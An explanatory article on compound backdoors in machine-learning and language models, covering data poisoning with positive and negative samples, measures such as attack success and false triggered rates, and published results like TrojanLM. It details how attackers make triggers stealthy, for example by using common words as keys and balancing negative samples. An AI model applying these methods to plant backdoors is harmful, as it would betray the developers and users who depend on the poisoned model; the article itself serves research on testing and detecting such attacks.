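# Compound backdoors: triggers that need several keys, and what they cost in success rate and model quality

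## What a backdoor is and how its effects are measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a machine-learning model during training, that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so routine testing tends to miss the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a network that reads street signs correctly, except that it classifies a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A compound backdoor has a trigger made of several separate cues, called keys, and activates only when all the keys are present together. For example, the keys could be two particular words in the same message.

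The name comes from software security, where a backdoor is a piece of malicious code, such as a login routine that accepts a password only the attacker knows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, point out that backdoored software and backdoored neural networks both behave normally for everyone who lacks the secret. But a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, so an inspector has no suspicious line of code to find. Gu and colleagues picture a second network that sits beside the first, detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Since the user usually fixes the design of the network, an attacker cannot add a second one, and training has to make the same weights do both jobs.

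### How training data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. A text classifier, for example, learns from messages paired with correct labels. The attacker inserts the trigger into some of these messages and replaces their correct labels with a target label. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error over all the examples. The easiest way to reduce the error on the altered examples is to connect the trigger with the target label, because the trigger is what those examples share. The error on the rest falls only if the model learns the ordinary task. The trained model therefore performs the ordinary task but gives the target label when the trigger is present. For a model that writes text, the attacker's chosen output takes the place of the label.

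A compound trigger needs more than this. A training example that contains every key and carries the attacker's output is a positive sample. A pile of positive samples fits the rule "both keys" no better than it fits the rule "the first key", so attackers add negative samples, which contain only some keys, or misplaced keys, and keep their correct output. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the training goal as a sum of three average errors, to be made as small as possible by the choice of weights $w$:

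$$\min_w \; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + L_{+}(w) + L_{-}(w)$$

The first term preserves the ordinary skill, the second rewards the attacker's output on positive samples, and the third penalises that output on negative ones. For a trigger with two conditions, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses four kinds of example, one for each combination of present and absent conditions, and three of them have a harmless output. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of keys. If each of $n$ keys has its own fixed place, there are $2^n-2$ ways to include some but not all of them, which is two for two keys, six for three and fourteen for four.

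### Jailbreaks, adversarial examples and plain mistakes

Backdoors and jailbreaks can both get a chatbot to do what its developer forbade. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terminology for the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack through the prompt that gets around restrictions on a model's output. The attacker needs only to send queries, and looks for wording that exploits existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker has to act before or during training, and then already knows the wording to use. A planted trigger may also work as a universal jailbreak, so the two can overlap.

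Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has tuned until a normal model gets them wrong. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from backdoors by what the attacker controls. An adversarial attacker controls the model's use but not its training, while a backdoor attacker controls the training but not the use. Someone still has to get the backdoor's trigger into an input.

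Unlike an ordinary error, a backdoor is planted deliberately, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA tested ways to find backdoors. Often the detector had flagged a model that was simply bad at some category. The paper also describes "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from unaltered data, such as an association between cows and grass. An attacker could exploit these although nobody planted them. Behaviour alone therefore does not always show whether a model has a backdoor, and part of what looks like a successful attack may also happen in a model without one.

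### Two kinds of attacker

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to introduce a backdoor. An attacker can upload either a poisoned dataset or a backdoored pre-trained model for others to use. These methods rest on two threat models, or sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do.

An attacker who supplies the model controls all of its training. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends out the design of a network, gets trained weights back and accepts them if their accuracy on a private set of test data reaches an agreed level. They also describe a user who downloads a finished model and adapts it. In both cases the supplier can add any data, change the settings of the training algorithm or set the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the user's accuracy check. Huang and colleagues assume this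 kind of attacker.

A contributor can only slip examples into data on which someone else will train. In Chen and colleagues' work, the contributor knows neither the model nor the rest of the data, and adds between about five and a few dozen samples, few enough for one dishonest member of a data-collection team to insert. Developers of language models are more exposed, because they take text from the public web and gather further data from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed number of documents, 250, was enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with more control than a contributor, who composes the training set but takes no part in the training.

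Negative samples increase a supplier's advantage over a contributor. For text, Huang and colleagues used five sets of negative samples, each by default as large as the set of positive ones. When the positive samples equal 10% of the original data, the negative ones equal another 50%. On their dataset of 16,000 short emotional messages, that makes 1,600 positive and 8,000 negative samples. A supplier needs some extra computing to train on them. A contributor would have to get all 9,600 doctored messages past whoever looks after the data, and Vassilev and colleagues note that data cleaning works better when the attacker's share is relatively large. Perhaps a contributor could manage with far fewer. The experiment with 250 documents doesn't settle this, because its trigger had only one part. A success rate obtained with full control of training is therefore evidence about dishonest suppliers,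 but doesn't show how likely a contributor is to succeed.

### Four measures

Let $f$ be the model under test, $t$ the target answer, and $x_i$ the $i$-th of $N$ test messages, with true label $y_i$. The same message is written $x_i^{+}$ when every key is in place and $x_i^{-}$ when the trigger is incomplete or misplaced. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

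Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary inputs without keys:

$$\text{Clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

A backdoored model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a clean model, which is a model of the same kind trained on unaltered data.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with the full trigger that produce the attacker's output:

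$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,[f(x_i^{+})=t]$$

The false triggered rate (FTR) is the share of test inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger that still produce it. Huang and colleagues leave out messages whose true answer is the target, since the target answer would be correct there:

$$\text{FTR}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq t}\,[f(x_i^{-})=t]}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_i\neq t}$$

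They compute a separate FTR for each kind of incomplete trigger. Souly and colleagues use a related measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. One minus that share is roughly an FTR.

The poisoning rate describes the training data:

$$\text{Poisoning rate}=\frac{\text{altered training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

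Papers calculate this fraction differently. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) counts the examples that received both the trigger and a changed label, as a share of all training data. The "10%" that Huang and colleagues report counts only the positive samples, not the negative ones, as a share of the original data.

### A worked example

Suppose a company buys a classifier that sorts customer messages into six categories: billing, delivery, returns, faults, accounts and praise. The supplier has planted a backdoor with two keys, A and B. The classifier sends any message containing both keys to "praise", where nobody will act on it. Of the 10,000 training messages, 300 contain both keys and are labelled "praise". Another 300 contain only A and 300 contain only B, all with correct labels. The poisoning rate is 3% counting only the messages with both keys (the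 positive samples) and 9% counting every message the supplier altered.

The company has 1,000 test messages, of which 160 really are praise and 840 are not. With invented but plausible results, the measures come out like this:

| Measure | Messages tested | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1,000, no keys | 920 correct (92.0%) | 925 correct (92.5%) |
| ASR | 1,000, both keys | 980 to "praise" (98.0%) | 170 to "praise" (17.0%) |
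| ASR without true praise | 840, both keys | 822 to "praise" (97.9%) | 18 to "praise" (2.1%) |
| FTR, key A only | 840, key A | 252 to "praise" (30.0%) | 17 to "praise" (2.0%) |
| FTR, key B only | 840, key B | 42 to "praise" (5.0%) | 17 to "praise" (2.0%) |

Clean accuracy drops by half a percentage point, which is within chance variation on 1,000 messages, so a buyer who checks only clean accuracy will accept the model.

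The clean model has no backdoor, and yet the attack "succeeds" on it 17% of the time. Most of these successes, 152 of the 170, are messages of praise that the model classified correctly. The same thing happens in published figures: on Huang and colleagues' six-label data, clean models had an ASR of about 16%, while their FTRs, which exclude true targets, stayed below 3%. *BITE* (2022) avoids the inflation by computing ASR only over test items whose true label is not the target, as in the table's third row. Shen and colleagues subtract the clean model's rate instead:

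$$\text{ASR difference}=\left|\,\text{ASR}(f_{\text{backdoored}})-\text{ASR}(f_{\text{clean}})\,\right|$$

In the example this gives 81 percentage points over all the messages and about 96 over those that are not praise.

Subtracting the rate at which a clean model gives the target answer is useful even after excluding inputs whose correct answer is already the target, because inserting a trigger changes the text. The change may confuse a clean model or make the target answer correct. In an extreme case, Shen and colleagues found that clean models gave the target answer between 79% and 91% of the time when the trigger rewrote whole sentences in another style. The backdoor would account for little of a 95% ASR in such an attack.

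Clean accuracy is measured on messages with no keys and ASR on messages with both, so neither reflects the 30% FTR for key A alone. A second model that ignored key B and reacted to key A by itself would in effect have a one-key backdoor. It could match the first model exactly on clean accuracy and ASR, but its FTR for key A would be around 98%. Averaging the FTRs for the two keys can also mislead, since the mean of 30% and 5% is 17.5%, which isn't close to either rate.

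Everyday testing would probably not reveal this. If key A occurs in one of every 200 ordinary messages, about five of 1,000 unfiltered test messages contain it, and the model responds wrongly to one or two of those.

### Why an attacker would want several keys

Every accidental activation is a chance for someone to notice the backdoor. The number of accidental activations depends on the FTR and on how often parts of the trigger appear in normal use. Suppose that A and B each occur in one message in 200, independently of each other. A backdoor that needs only A would then have its trigger appear in one message in 200, and a backdoor that needs both would have it appear in one in 40,000. Real words are usually not independent, because words about the same subject tend to appear together, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

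The reduction in misfires also shrinks if the model reacts to single keys. With the FTRs in the example, the company would see nearly two misfires per 1,000 messages, against about five for a one-key backdoor. That is less than a threefold reduction, compared with the two-hundredfold reduction given by the simple arithmetic. Extra keys did help the attacker in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), where false activations on ordinary queries fell from about 1% with one trigger word to 0.3% or less with two or more.

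Several keys may also make the input less conspicuous. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will activate the backdoor by accident. An attacker with a single key can use an odd word, but odd words are easy to notice and tend to raise a text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Defenders can compute perplexity automatically. With several keys, only the combination has to be rare, so each key can be a common word. Huang and colleagues also scatter the keys over different parts of the prompt, so that no single part changes much. An input with only some of the keys can also appear harmless, as *LoRAScan* (2026) notes, provided the backdoor stays inactive until all the keys are present.

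## Which triggers count as compound

The requirement that every key be present has an exact form. Let $K$ be a set of at least two keys, and let $S$ be the keys that a given input contains. The trigger is compound when, for every subset $S$ of $K$,

$$\text{the backdoor activates on } S \iff S=K$$

A trigger counts as compound only if the complete set of keys activates the backdoor and no smaller set does. A four-key backdoor that activates on any three of its keys therefore doesn't count, even if no key works alone.

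Trained models are rarely so exact, so a usable test needs thresholds. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review with experiments on image classifiers, propose two of them, $\tau$ for the complete trigger and $\epsilon$ for everything less:

$$\text{ASR}(K)\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{S\subsetneq K}\text{ASR}(S)\le\epsilon$$

$\text{ASR}(S)$ is the success rate on inputs that contain exactly the keys in $S$, excluding inputs whose true label is the target. When $S$ is incomplete, this rate is an FTR. Because the condition uses the maximum and not the average, a model fails if even one incomplete set works too often. Lian and colleagues set $\tau$ at 80% and $\epsilon$ at 20%. They use the label "necessary composition" when a model passes, "independently effective" when one piece of the trigger reaches 80% by itself, and "partial composition" for anything between the two.

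The classifier in the worked example, with an ASR of 97.9% and FTRs of 30% and 5%, shows only partial composition, although its supplier designed the backdoor to be compound. The same model would pass at an $\epsilon$ of 30%, so a claim that a backdoor is compound is hard to interpret without the thresholds. Some models pass by a wide margin. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model that gave the target answer every time both keys were in place, and at most 2.06% of the time for any incomplete or misplaced trigger.

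The tester inserts every subset of the keys into the same test messages and records how often the model gives the target answer. This takes $2^n$ rounds for $n$ keys, which is four rounds for two keys and sixteen for four. The tester should also run the same rounds on a clean model for comparison. Because the tester must already know the keys, this test can check a claimed attack but can't find an unknown one.

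### Truth tables for two keys

With two keys, the four rounds are the rows of a truth table. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes triggers that join words by "and", "or" or "xor". The table below shows these three conditions and a fourth, in which key B switches off a backdoor that key A would otherwise activate. The last column gives the number of messages of each kind among 40,000, where each key again appears independently in one message in 200.

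| Key A | Key B | AND | OR | XOR | A AND NOT B | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | normal | normal | normal | normal | 39,601 |
| present | absent | normal | activates | activates | activates | 199 |
| absent | present | normal | activates | activates | normal | 199 |
| present | present | activates | activates | normal | normal | 1 |
| Accidental activations | | 1 | 399 | 398 | 199 | |

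Only AND is compound, and the other conditions misfire hundreds of times as often.

As the worked example showed, clean accuracy and ASR leave out the two rows with a single key, which are the only rows where AND and OR differ. A tester who tried the two keys only together would miss an XOR backdoor.

### Several independent triggers

An attacker, or several attackers who don't know of one another, can plant more than one trigger in the same model. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, call this a multi-trigger backdoor attack, or MTBA. They put ten kinds of image trigger into one training set, each in its own 1% of the images. When all ten had the same target label, they formed an OR condition, in which any one trigger was enough. The models gave that label to 98.5% of test images with just one trigger, averaged over the triggers and four model designs.

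The same thing works in text. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three two-word names as triggers in one language model. Each name activated its backdoor between 88% and 92% of the time, within about two percentage points of its rate as the only trigger.

A backdoor trained on images that each contain several patterns can still work as an OR, activating when only one pattern is present. Li and colleagues also blended four triggers into one "hybrid" pattern, which succeeded at least 90% of the time. Two of its components still succeeded alone, at 53% and 21% by the end of training, and one of them had reached 97% earlier. The components appeared only together in the training data, so no example trained the model to require more than one.

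### A trigger split among participants

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a distributed backdoor attack on this setup. The researchers split an image pattern into pieces and gave each attacker one piece to insert into local training images, which all received the same target label. At test time, the whole pattern succeeded more often than any single piece, even though no training image had contained the whole pattern.

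This attack splits the training among several attackers, but each one teaches the model that a single piece is enough, so the trigger is less compound than it looks. Lian and colleagues tested 60 models trained on four separate pieces, using all 15 non-empty subsets of those pieces. No model needed all four. In 17 models, even the complete pattern stayed below 80% success. Of the other 43, 19 reached 80% on a single piece and 24 showed partial composition, needing two or three pieces. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete pattern's success rate, so these backdoors are much closer to OR than to AND.

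Another 60 models from the same experiments, in which every attacker trained on the complete pattern, show why the test has to include every subset. None of these models passed either, because in each of the 57 that had learned the trigger, some incomplete set of pieces still succeeded more than 20% of the time. A tester who tried pieces one at a time might have called these backdoors compound, because the best single piece worked only 19% as well as the whole pattern. These results come from small patches in image classification and may not hold for other kinds of key. The attack is a common baseline, but Lian and colleagues looked at fifteen papers that used it as one and found none that reported whether single pieces worked.

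### A cue that switches the backdoor off

*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes images that contain both a trigger and a "suppressor" pattern. The trigger alone leads to the attacker's class, but the two together do not, as in the AND-NOT column of the table. A suppressor isn't a key, since the backdoor works without it. Counting the absence of B as a key would add almost no selectivity because nearly every message lacks B, and 199 of the 200 messages with A would still activate the backdoor.

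A trigger can combine several keys with a suppressor. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) study models that turn camera images, arm positions and written instructions into a robot's movements. One of their backdoors needs a signal in the arm-position data and an activating word at the end of the instruction. When a restoring word replaced the activating word, the backdoor never activated, even though the arm-position signal was still present. They describe this as suppression, but a plain AND would give the same result, because each instruction ends with only one of the two words and the activating word is therefore missing. To show that the restoring word has any effect, a tester would have to include both words, or compare the restoring word with no added word.

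### Hard cases

Containing several words does not make a fixed phrase compound. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested a model whose only trigger was a two-word name. The full name succeeded about 87% of the time, the first word alone 43% and the second 41%. An unrelated name, which shows the model's ordinary error rate, gave the target label about 20% of the time. Above that baseline, each word had roughly a third of the full name's effect, so the phrase fails the test. Reversing the words also lowered the rate, whereas an AND of the two words would work equally well in either order. A phrase that works only as a unit is better treated as one key. A compound trigger of two words should still work when other text separates them.

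Planting more triggers can make a phrase even less compound. When the same model learned the name alongside other triggers that it represented similarly, the success rate of the first word alone rose from 43% to 71%.

When the trigger is a long sentence, the attacker may insert more words than the model uses. For example, three words of a ten-word sentence may be enough to activate the backdoor. If all three are necessary and no other fragment works, the trigger is compound with three keys, regardless of what the attacker intended. If several different fragments work, it is an OR of fragments. Testing every subset of the ten words would take 1,024 rounds. If extra words never make activation less likely, eleven rounds are enough to check whether every word is necessary, one with the full sentence and one with each word removed. If every removal stops the backdoor, all smaller sets will fail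 too. This assumption doesn't hold for triggers with a suppressor or an XOR, because adding a word can then prevent activation.

Two words that nearly always occur together, such as the halves of a place name, can still form an AND trigger, because the definition depends on how the model responds, not on how often the keys appear together in ordinary text. Requiring both words gives the attacker little benefit, though, because the complete trigger appears almost as often as either word does. A tester also has to write unnatural messages to check each key alone, since everyday data contain almost no such examples.

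If a word counts in only one part of the input, the definition of the key has to include its position. Huang and colleagues placed one key in the instruction of a prompt and the other in the text to be processed. At first, their models also activated when both words were in the same part, an arrangement that had never occurred in training. This would be correct behaviour if a key were just a word, but it is a false activation here because the attacker intended each word to count only in its own part. Testing for position also requires more cases. Each of the two words can be absent, in its own part or in the other part, which makes nine arrangements. Huang and colleagues measured the seven incomplete or misplaced ones, which leaves out the full trigger and the ordinary prompt with neither word.

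The position of a trigger word does not count as a separate key, because it cannot be present without the word. A property such as input length can count as one. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* has two keys, a token at the start of the input and a minimum input length, because either can occur without the other.

A topic combined with a language also counts as compound, for the same reason. A question can be about elections or in Portuguese without being both. Huang and colleagues suggest a related combination, a language and a particular word, as a way to harm only one group of users, though they did not test it. A tester cannot simply add or delete a topic or a language, and has to collect or translate messages for each row. It can also be unclear whether a key is present, since a message may mix languages or mention an election in passing. A person who always writes in Portuguese supplies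 the language key with every message, so for that person the topic is the only key, even though the backdoor has two keys for users as a whole.

### One label for opposite conditions

Recent papers use "multi-trigger" both for attacks that any key activates and for attacks that need all the keys. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, define multi-trigger attacks as ones that work only when all the triggers appear together, and they include the attack by Huang and colleagues. Li and colleagues instead use the term for attacks that any one trigger can activate. Sivapiromrat and colleagues allow triggers to act "independently or jointly", but the names they planted acted independently. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, use the label both for distinct triggers in one model and for components that form a single condition. Syeda and Elmahallawy call a backdoor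 that needs three cues at once "Multi-Trigger". *LoRAScan* distinguishes the two conditions, using "multi-trigger" for any key and "composite trigger" for all keys.

Surveys can blur the difference further. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) groups "composite and encrypted multi-backdoors" together. It lists their success rates, 100% and about 100%, in adjacent rows but gives no false triggered rates. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes composite triggers that need two conditions, then backdoors split into parts, each with its own trigger. It does not specify whether the attacker needs all of those parts.

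Whether an attack counts as compound matters because the same number can mean success for one kind of attack and failure for the other. Li and colleagues report 98.5% on images with one trigger each. In a compound backdoor, those images would contain only part of the trigger, so 98.5% would be the false triggered rate and the attack would have failed. The training data also differ, because an "any key" attack pairs a single key with the attacker's label, while an "all keys" attack pairs it with the correct label, as a negative sample. Success with an "any key" attack is therefore no evidence that a model can learn an "all keys" one, and its poisoning rate and clean accuracy don't reflect the effect of negative samples.

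Results about defences don't carry over to compound backdoors either. Li and colleagues argue that detection methods work poorly against their attack because it creates many shortcuts from triggers to labels, and the methods are designed for one. A compound backdoor can have a single target and a single complete trigger, so if the same methods miss it, the failure must have another cause.

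## Why models react to part of a trigger, and how training corrects it

Suppose the supplier of the customer-message classifier trains it on ordinary messages and on messages with both keys, but on none with a single key. The supplier wants the rule "A and B", but the rules "A", "B" and "A or B" have the same training error, because all four give the same result when a message has both keys or neither.

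In the truth table for two keys, this training set fills in two rows and leaves the two single-key rows blank. Each blank can be "normal" or "activates", which gives the four rules. With $n$ keys, all $2^n-2$ incomplete combinations are blank, so the number of rules that fit is

$$2^{\,2^n-2}$$

With three keys, training only on clean samples and samples with all three keys leaves the model's response to A, B, C, AB, AC and BC unspecified, so 64 rules fit the data and only one of them is the compound trigger. Excluding every rule in which an extra key can switch the backdoor off, such as one where A activates it and B deactivates it, still leaves 18, including "any two of the three" and "A together with B or C". Adding more samples with all three keys does not help, because all these rules fit them equally well.

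### Why the easier key tends to win

Research on shortcut learning partly explains why models react to part of a trigger. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't the one the trainer intended. For an attacker who wants a compound trigger, a single key is a shortcut. The rule a model learns depends on its design, its starting weights and the training algorithm.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which an object's colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. After training, they could read colour almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. They could read shape much less accurately, and in some layers less accurately than before training. Colour was also easier to read than shape in the untrained network, so the preference existed before the network had seen any labels.

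A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a hard one even when the easy cue is less reliable. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of binary digits that contained both kinds of cue. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it. When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and adding layers strengthened this tendency. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, enlarging one object made the network rely more on that object's colour.

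A small calculation shows how availability could decide between two keys. Let each key add to a score, and let the backdoor activate when the score passes half its value for the full trigger. Key A produces a signal of strength $a$ in the network and key B a signal of strength 1. If the keys always appear together and their weights start at zero, training raises each weight in proportion to the key's signal. A key's contribution is its weight times its signal, so key A's share of the full score is

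$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}$$

If the two keys have equally strong signals, each contributes half the score, and a message with only one key scores exactly at the threshold. If key A's signal is twice as strong as key B's, A contributes 80% of the score and B contributes 20%. Key A can then activate the backdoor alone but key B cannot, even though both predict the target label perfectly.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards available cues in linear models, which work much like this sum. But their two cues sometimes pointed to different labels. Those disagreements help determine how much weight each cue should get, and they don't occur when keys always appear together.

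*BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports results that fit this account. It tests attacks on models that read both images and text, with one key in the text and the other in the image, trained without single-key negative samples. For three of the attackers' five goals, such as making the model refuse every request, the text key alone succeeded at least 98% of the time and the image key alone less than 4%. In the simplest attack, the imbalance remained after five passes through the training data. Once the text key alone produces the right output for every positive sample, almost no error remains to train the model to use the image.

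The difference in availability may have been extreme, though. The simplest attack used a small patch of noise as its image key. When the researchers made that patch the only trigger, at the same poisoning rate, the models refused at most about 5% of the time, so they had barely learned to detect it.

### Where the explanation is conjecture

In the strongest version of this account, a network uses only the simplest cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found this in networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks relied entirely on the digit. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to have one clearly simpler cue, and they conjecture that the result applies more widely. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports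 a milder pattern, in which complex cues can keep some of their predictive power.

It is also hard to say in general what makes a cue simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "features" had no general, rigorous definition. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

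For word triggers, then, it is reasonable to guess that the key the model distinguishes more easily will dominate. A better test would be to measure how easily an untrained or clean model distinguishes each key, predict which one will dominate, and only then plant the backdoor. Even if the prediction were correct, it would not show whether the weaker key also works alone.

### How negative samples remove the ambiguity

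A negative sample with only key A and its correct label contradicts the rules "A" and "A or B". One with only key B contradicts "B" and "A or B". With both kinds of sample, "A and B" is the only rule that fits. If the attacker includes only the first kind, the model can still learn the rule "B".

With three keys, 64 rules fit at first, and each of the six kinds of negative sample halves that number until one is left. Syeda and Elmahallawy trained their three-key robot backdoor on all six kinds. If an extra key never switches the backdoor off, an attacker, like a tester, needs only the $n$ combinations with a single key missing. For ten keys, that means 10 kinds of negative sample instead of 1,022. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack called SOS whose negative samples each contain all but one of the trigger words. The smaller set is enough only if the model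 learns that extra keys never switch the backdoor off, so a tester should still try the combinations with fewer keys.

The labels of the negative samples matter as much as their keys. If all 300 messages with only key A in the customer-service example were about billing, the model could learn that A means "billing", and the supplier would have planted a second backdoor by accident. If all were praise, they would teach the model to react to A alone, which is the fault they should correct. If none were praise, A would count as evidence against praise, and the model might misfile real praise that contains the word.

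The solution is to draw negative samples from every class in its usual proportion. About 48 of the 300 messages would then be praise, since praise makes up 16% of the company's messages. The presence of A without B would give no information about the label $y$:

$$P(y \mid \text{A without B}) = P(y)$$

The SOS attack likewise takes its negative samples from both the target class and the others.

The number of negative samples matters too. Without any, every altered message that contains A has the label "praise", so A has a predictivity of 100%. Adding the 300 messages with only A lowers this to 58% (348 of 600), while the combination of A and B stays at 100%. Adding only 30 would lower it to about 92%, which might not be enough for a very available key, since Hermann and Lampinen saw an easy cue beat a more reliable one.

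Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should switch to a more complex rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data:

$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{data given the rule})$$

A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that extra length. Under this theory, a network might treat ten negative samples as exceptions to the rule "A", but thousands of exceptions would take longer to describe than the rule "A and B". Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a partly artificial benchmark, and it doesn't yet predict how many negative samples a real backdoor needs.

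Negative samples should also resemble positive ones in everything except the missing key. If the attacker adds a sentence only to the positive samples, an odd sentence becomes another cue that predicts the target.

### Early evidence from TrojanLM

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* compares training with and without negative samples. In its attack, TrojanLM, a supplier publishes a backdoored language model. A user then adds a small component for a particular task and trains on clean data. "Partial tuning" trains only the added component, while "full tuning" also trains the language model.

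The triggers were four single nouns, four noun-verb pairs, and four noun-adjective pairs. The researchers had a text generator write a fluent sentence around the trigger words and inserted it into an existing text. For each sentence with both words, they generated two negative samples that each contained only one of the words. The negative samples share the style of the positive ones, so the presence of an inserted sentence is not enough to predict the target.

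The first task was to detect toxic comments with the language models BERT and XLNet. The table shows accuracy on comments that contained only one of the two required words.

| Model | Keys | Partial tuning, without negative samples | Partial tuning, with | Full tuning, without | Full tuning, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | noun and verb | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| BERT | noun and adjective | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
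| XLNet | noun and verb | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| XLNet | noun and adjective | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

Without negative samples, XLNet misclassified four out of five comments that contained only one word of a noun–verb pair, an accuracy of 0.20. If each word appeared in half of the comments, even the weaker word must have caused errors at least 60% of the time on average. XLNet had therefore learned something close to "A or B", which does not fit the idea that a network uses one cue and ignores the rest. BERT's accuracy of 0.57 is harder to interpret, because one word may have worked nearly every time and the other hardly ever, or each may have worked about half the time.

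Full tuning on clean data raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points even without negative samples. The trigger words were common, so some clean comments probably contained one of them and acted as natural negative samples. But there were too few to correct the model.

Negative samples also worked in text completion, where the backdoor made GPT-2 write toxic text. Under partial tuning, prompts with only one word of a noun–verb pair led to toxic text 55% of the time without negative samples and 9% with them. For noun–adjective pairs, the rate fell from 66% to 4%. Prompts with no inserted sentence led to toxic text about 4% and 3% of the time, so some of the remaining toxicity was not due to the backdoor. In question answering, negative samples improved F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by more than 18% for BERT and 30% for XLNet on passages with only one word of a noun–verb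 pair.

Negative samples worked less well for an XOR trigger, which should activate on either word alone but not on both. When the target was "toxic", they raised accuracy on inputs that should not activate the backdoor from 10–17% to at least 98%. When the target was "benign", they raised it from 1% to only about 45%. A score that adds up evidence from the two words can represent AND with a high enough threshold, but not XOR, because XOR requires a lower score for both words together than for either one alone.

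### Why the cost varies

The next table compares the TrojanLM success rates for one word and for two. The two-word backdoors used negative samples.

| Task and model | Tuning | One noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign comment to "toxic", BERT | partial | 99.3% | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Toxic comment to "benign", BERT | partial | 98.5% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Benign comment to "toxic", XLNet | partial | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
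| Toxic comment to "benign", XLNet | partial | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Question answering, BERT | full | 83.0% | 92.5% | 87.9% |
| Question answering, XLNet | full | 78.8% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Toxic text completion, GPT-2 | partial | 97.0% | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Toxic text completion, GPT-2 | full | 73.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |

With the second word, results were up to 4.8 percentage points lower in one setting and almost 19 points higher in another. Each toxicity figure comes from 800 test inputs, so chance variation in the inputs could easily explain the differences for XLNet, but not the first drop for BERT.

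The backdoors barely changed performance on ordinary inputs. In the setting with that drop, the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was 0.981 with either one or two trigger words, against 0.984 for a clean model. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 79.3% of ordinary questions with the one-word backdoor and 79.6% with the noun–verb one, against 80.1% when clean. In text completion, perplexity was 9.84 with one trigger word and 9.88 with two, against 9.75 for the clean model.

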